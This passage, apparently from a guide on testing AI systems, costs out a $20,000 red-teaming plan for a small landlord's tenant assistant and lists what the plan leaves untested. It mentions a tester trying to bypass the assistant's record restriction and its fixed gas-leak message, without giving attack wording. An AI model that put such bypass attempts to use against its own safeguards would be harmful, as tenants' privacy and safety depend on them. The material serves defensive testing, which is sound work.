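Suppose a company of five uses a rented model to run an assistant that answers tenants' questions, looks up tenancies and books repairs. The company worries that the assistant might reveal another tenant's address, or tell someone who smells gas to wait for a repair appointment. Staff time costs $50 an hour and outside experts cost $200.

| Step | Who does it | Cost |
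|---|---|---|
| Write the threat model and remove permissions the assistant doesn't need | Staff, 40 hours | $2,000 |
| Build a test copy with fictitious tenants and set up a free tool | Staff, 40 hours | $2,000 |
| Attack the assistant by hand and pick attempts for the tool to vary | Security tester, 40 hours | $8,000 |
| Write gas-leak scenarios and judge the replies | Gas engineer, 10 hours | $2,000 |
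| Run 3,000 automated attempts and check 280 of the replies | Tool, $300; staff, 14 hours | $1,000 |
| Retest the fixes | Security tester, 10 hours; staff, 20 hours | $3,000 |
| Read complaints and retest after updates for a year | Staff, 40 hours | $2,000 |

The first step may prevent more harm than all the others. Like the retailer, the company can restrict the assistant to the logged-in user's record and have it answer any mention of the danger, in this case gas, with a fixed message. The tester can then focus on trying to bypass these two protections.

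If five similar companies shared the first two steps, each would save $3,200, enough for another 16 hours with the security tester.

The plan leaves a lot untested, and the company should put this in writing for its managers and clients:

- **Rare failures.** If testers find a type of failure at a rate of 0.005 per hour, 40 hours give only an 18% chance of finding it.
- **Infrequent mistakes in ordinary use.** With 1,500 automated attempts for each threat, even a clean result allows a failure rate of 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million. The limit would be higher if the grader missed failures or the attempts didn't resemble real messages.
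- **The model itself.** Nobody will look at its training or internal workings, and the company can't fix what the supplier won't.
- **Languages and harms that nobody on the team thought of.** Tenants who write in another language may get worse advice.
- **Changes between retests.** The supplier may update the model on a Monday and the company may notice on a Friday.

These gaps may be acceptable for an assistant that answers questions and books plumbers. If the company also wanted it to unlock front doors for repair workers, $20,000 would not be enough, and the cheapest safe choice would be to leave that feature out.
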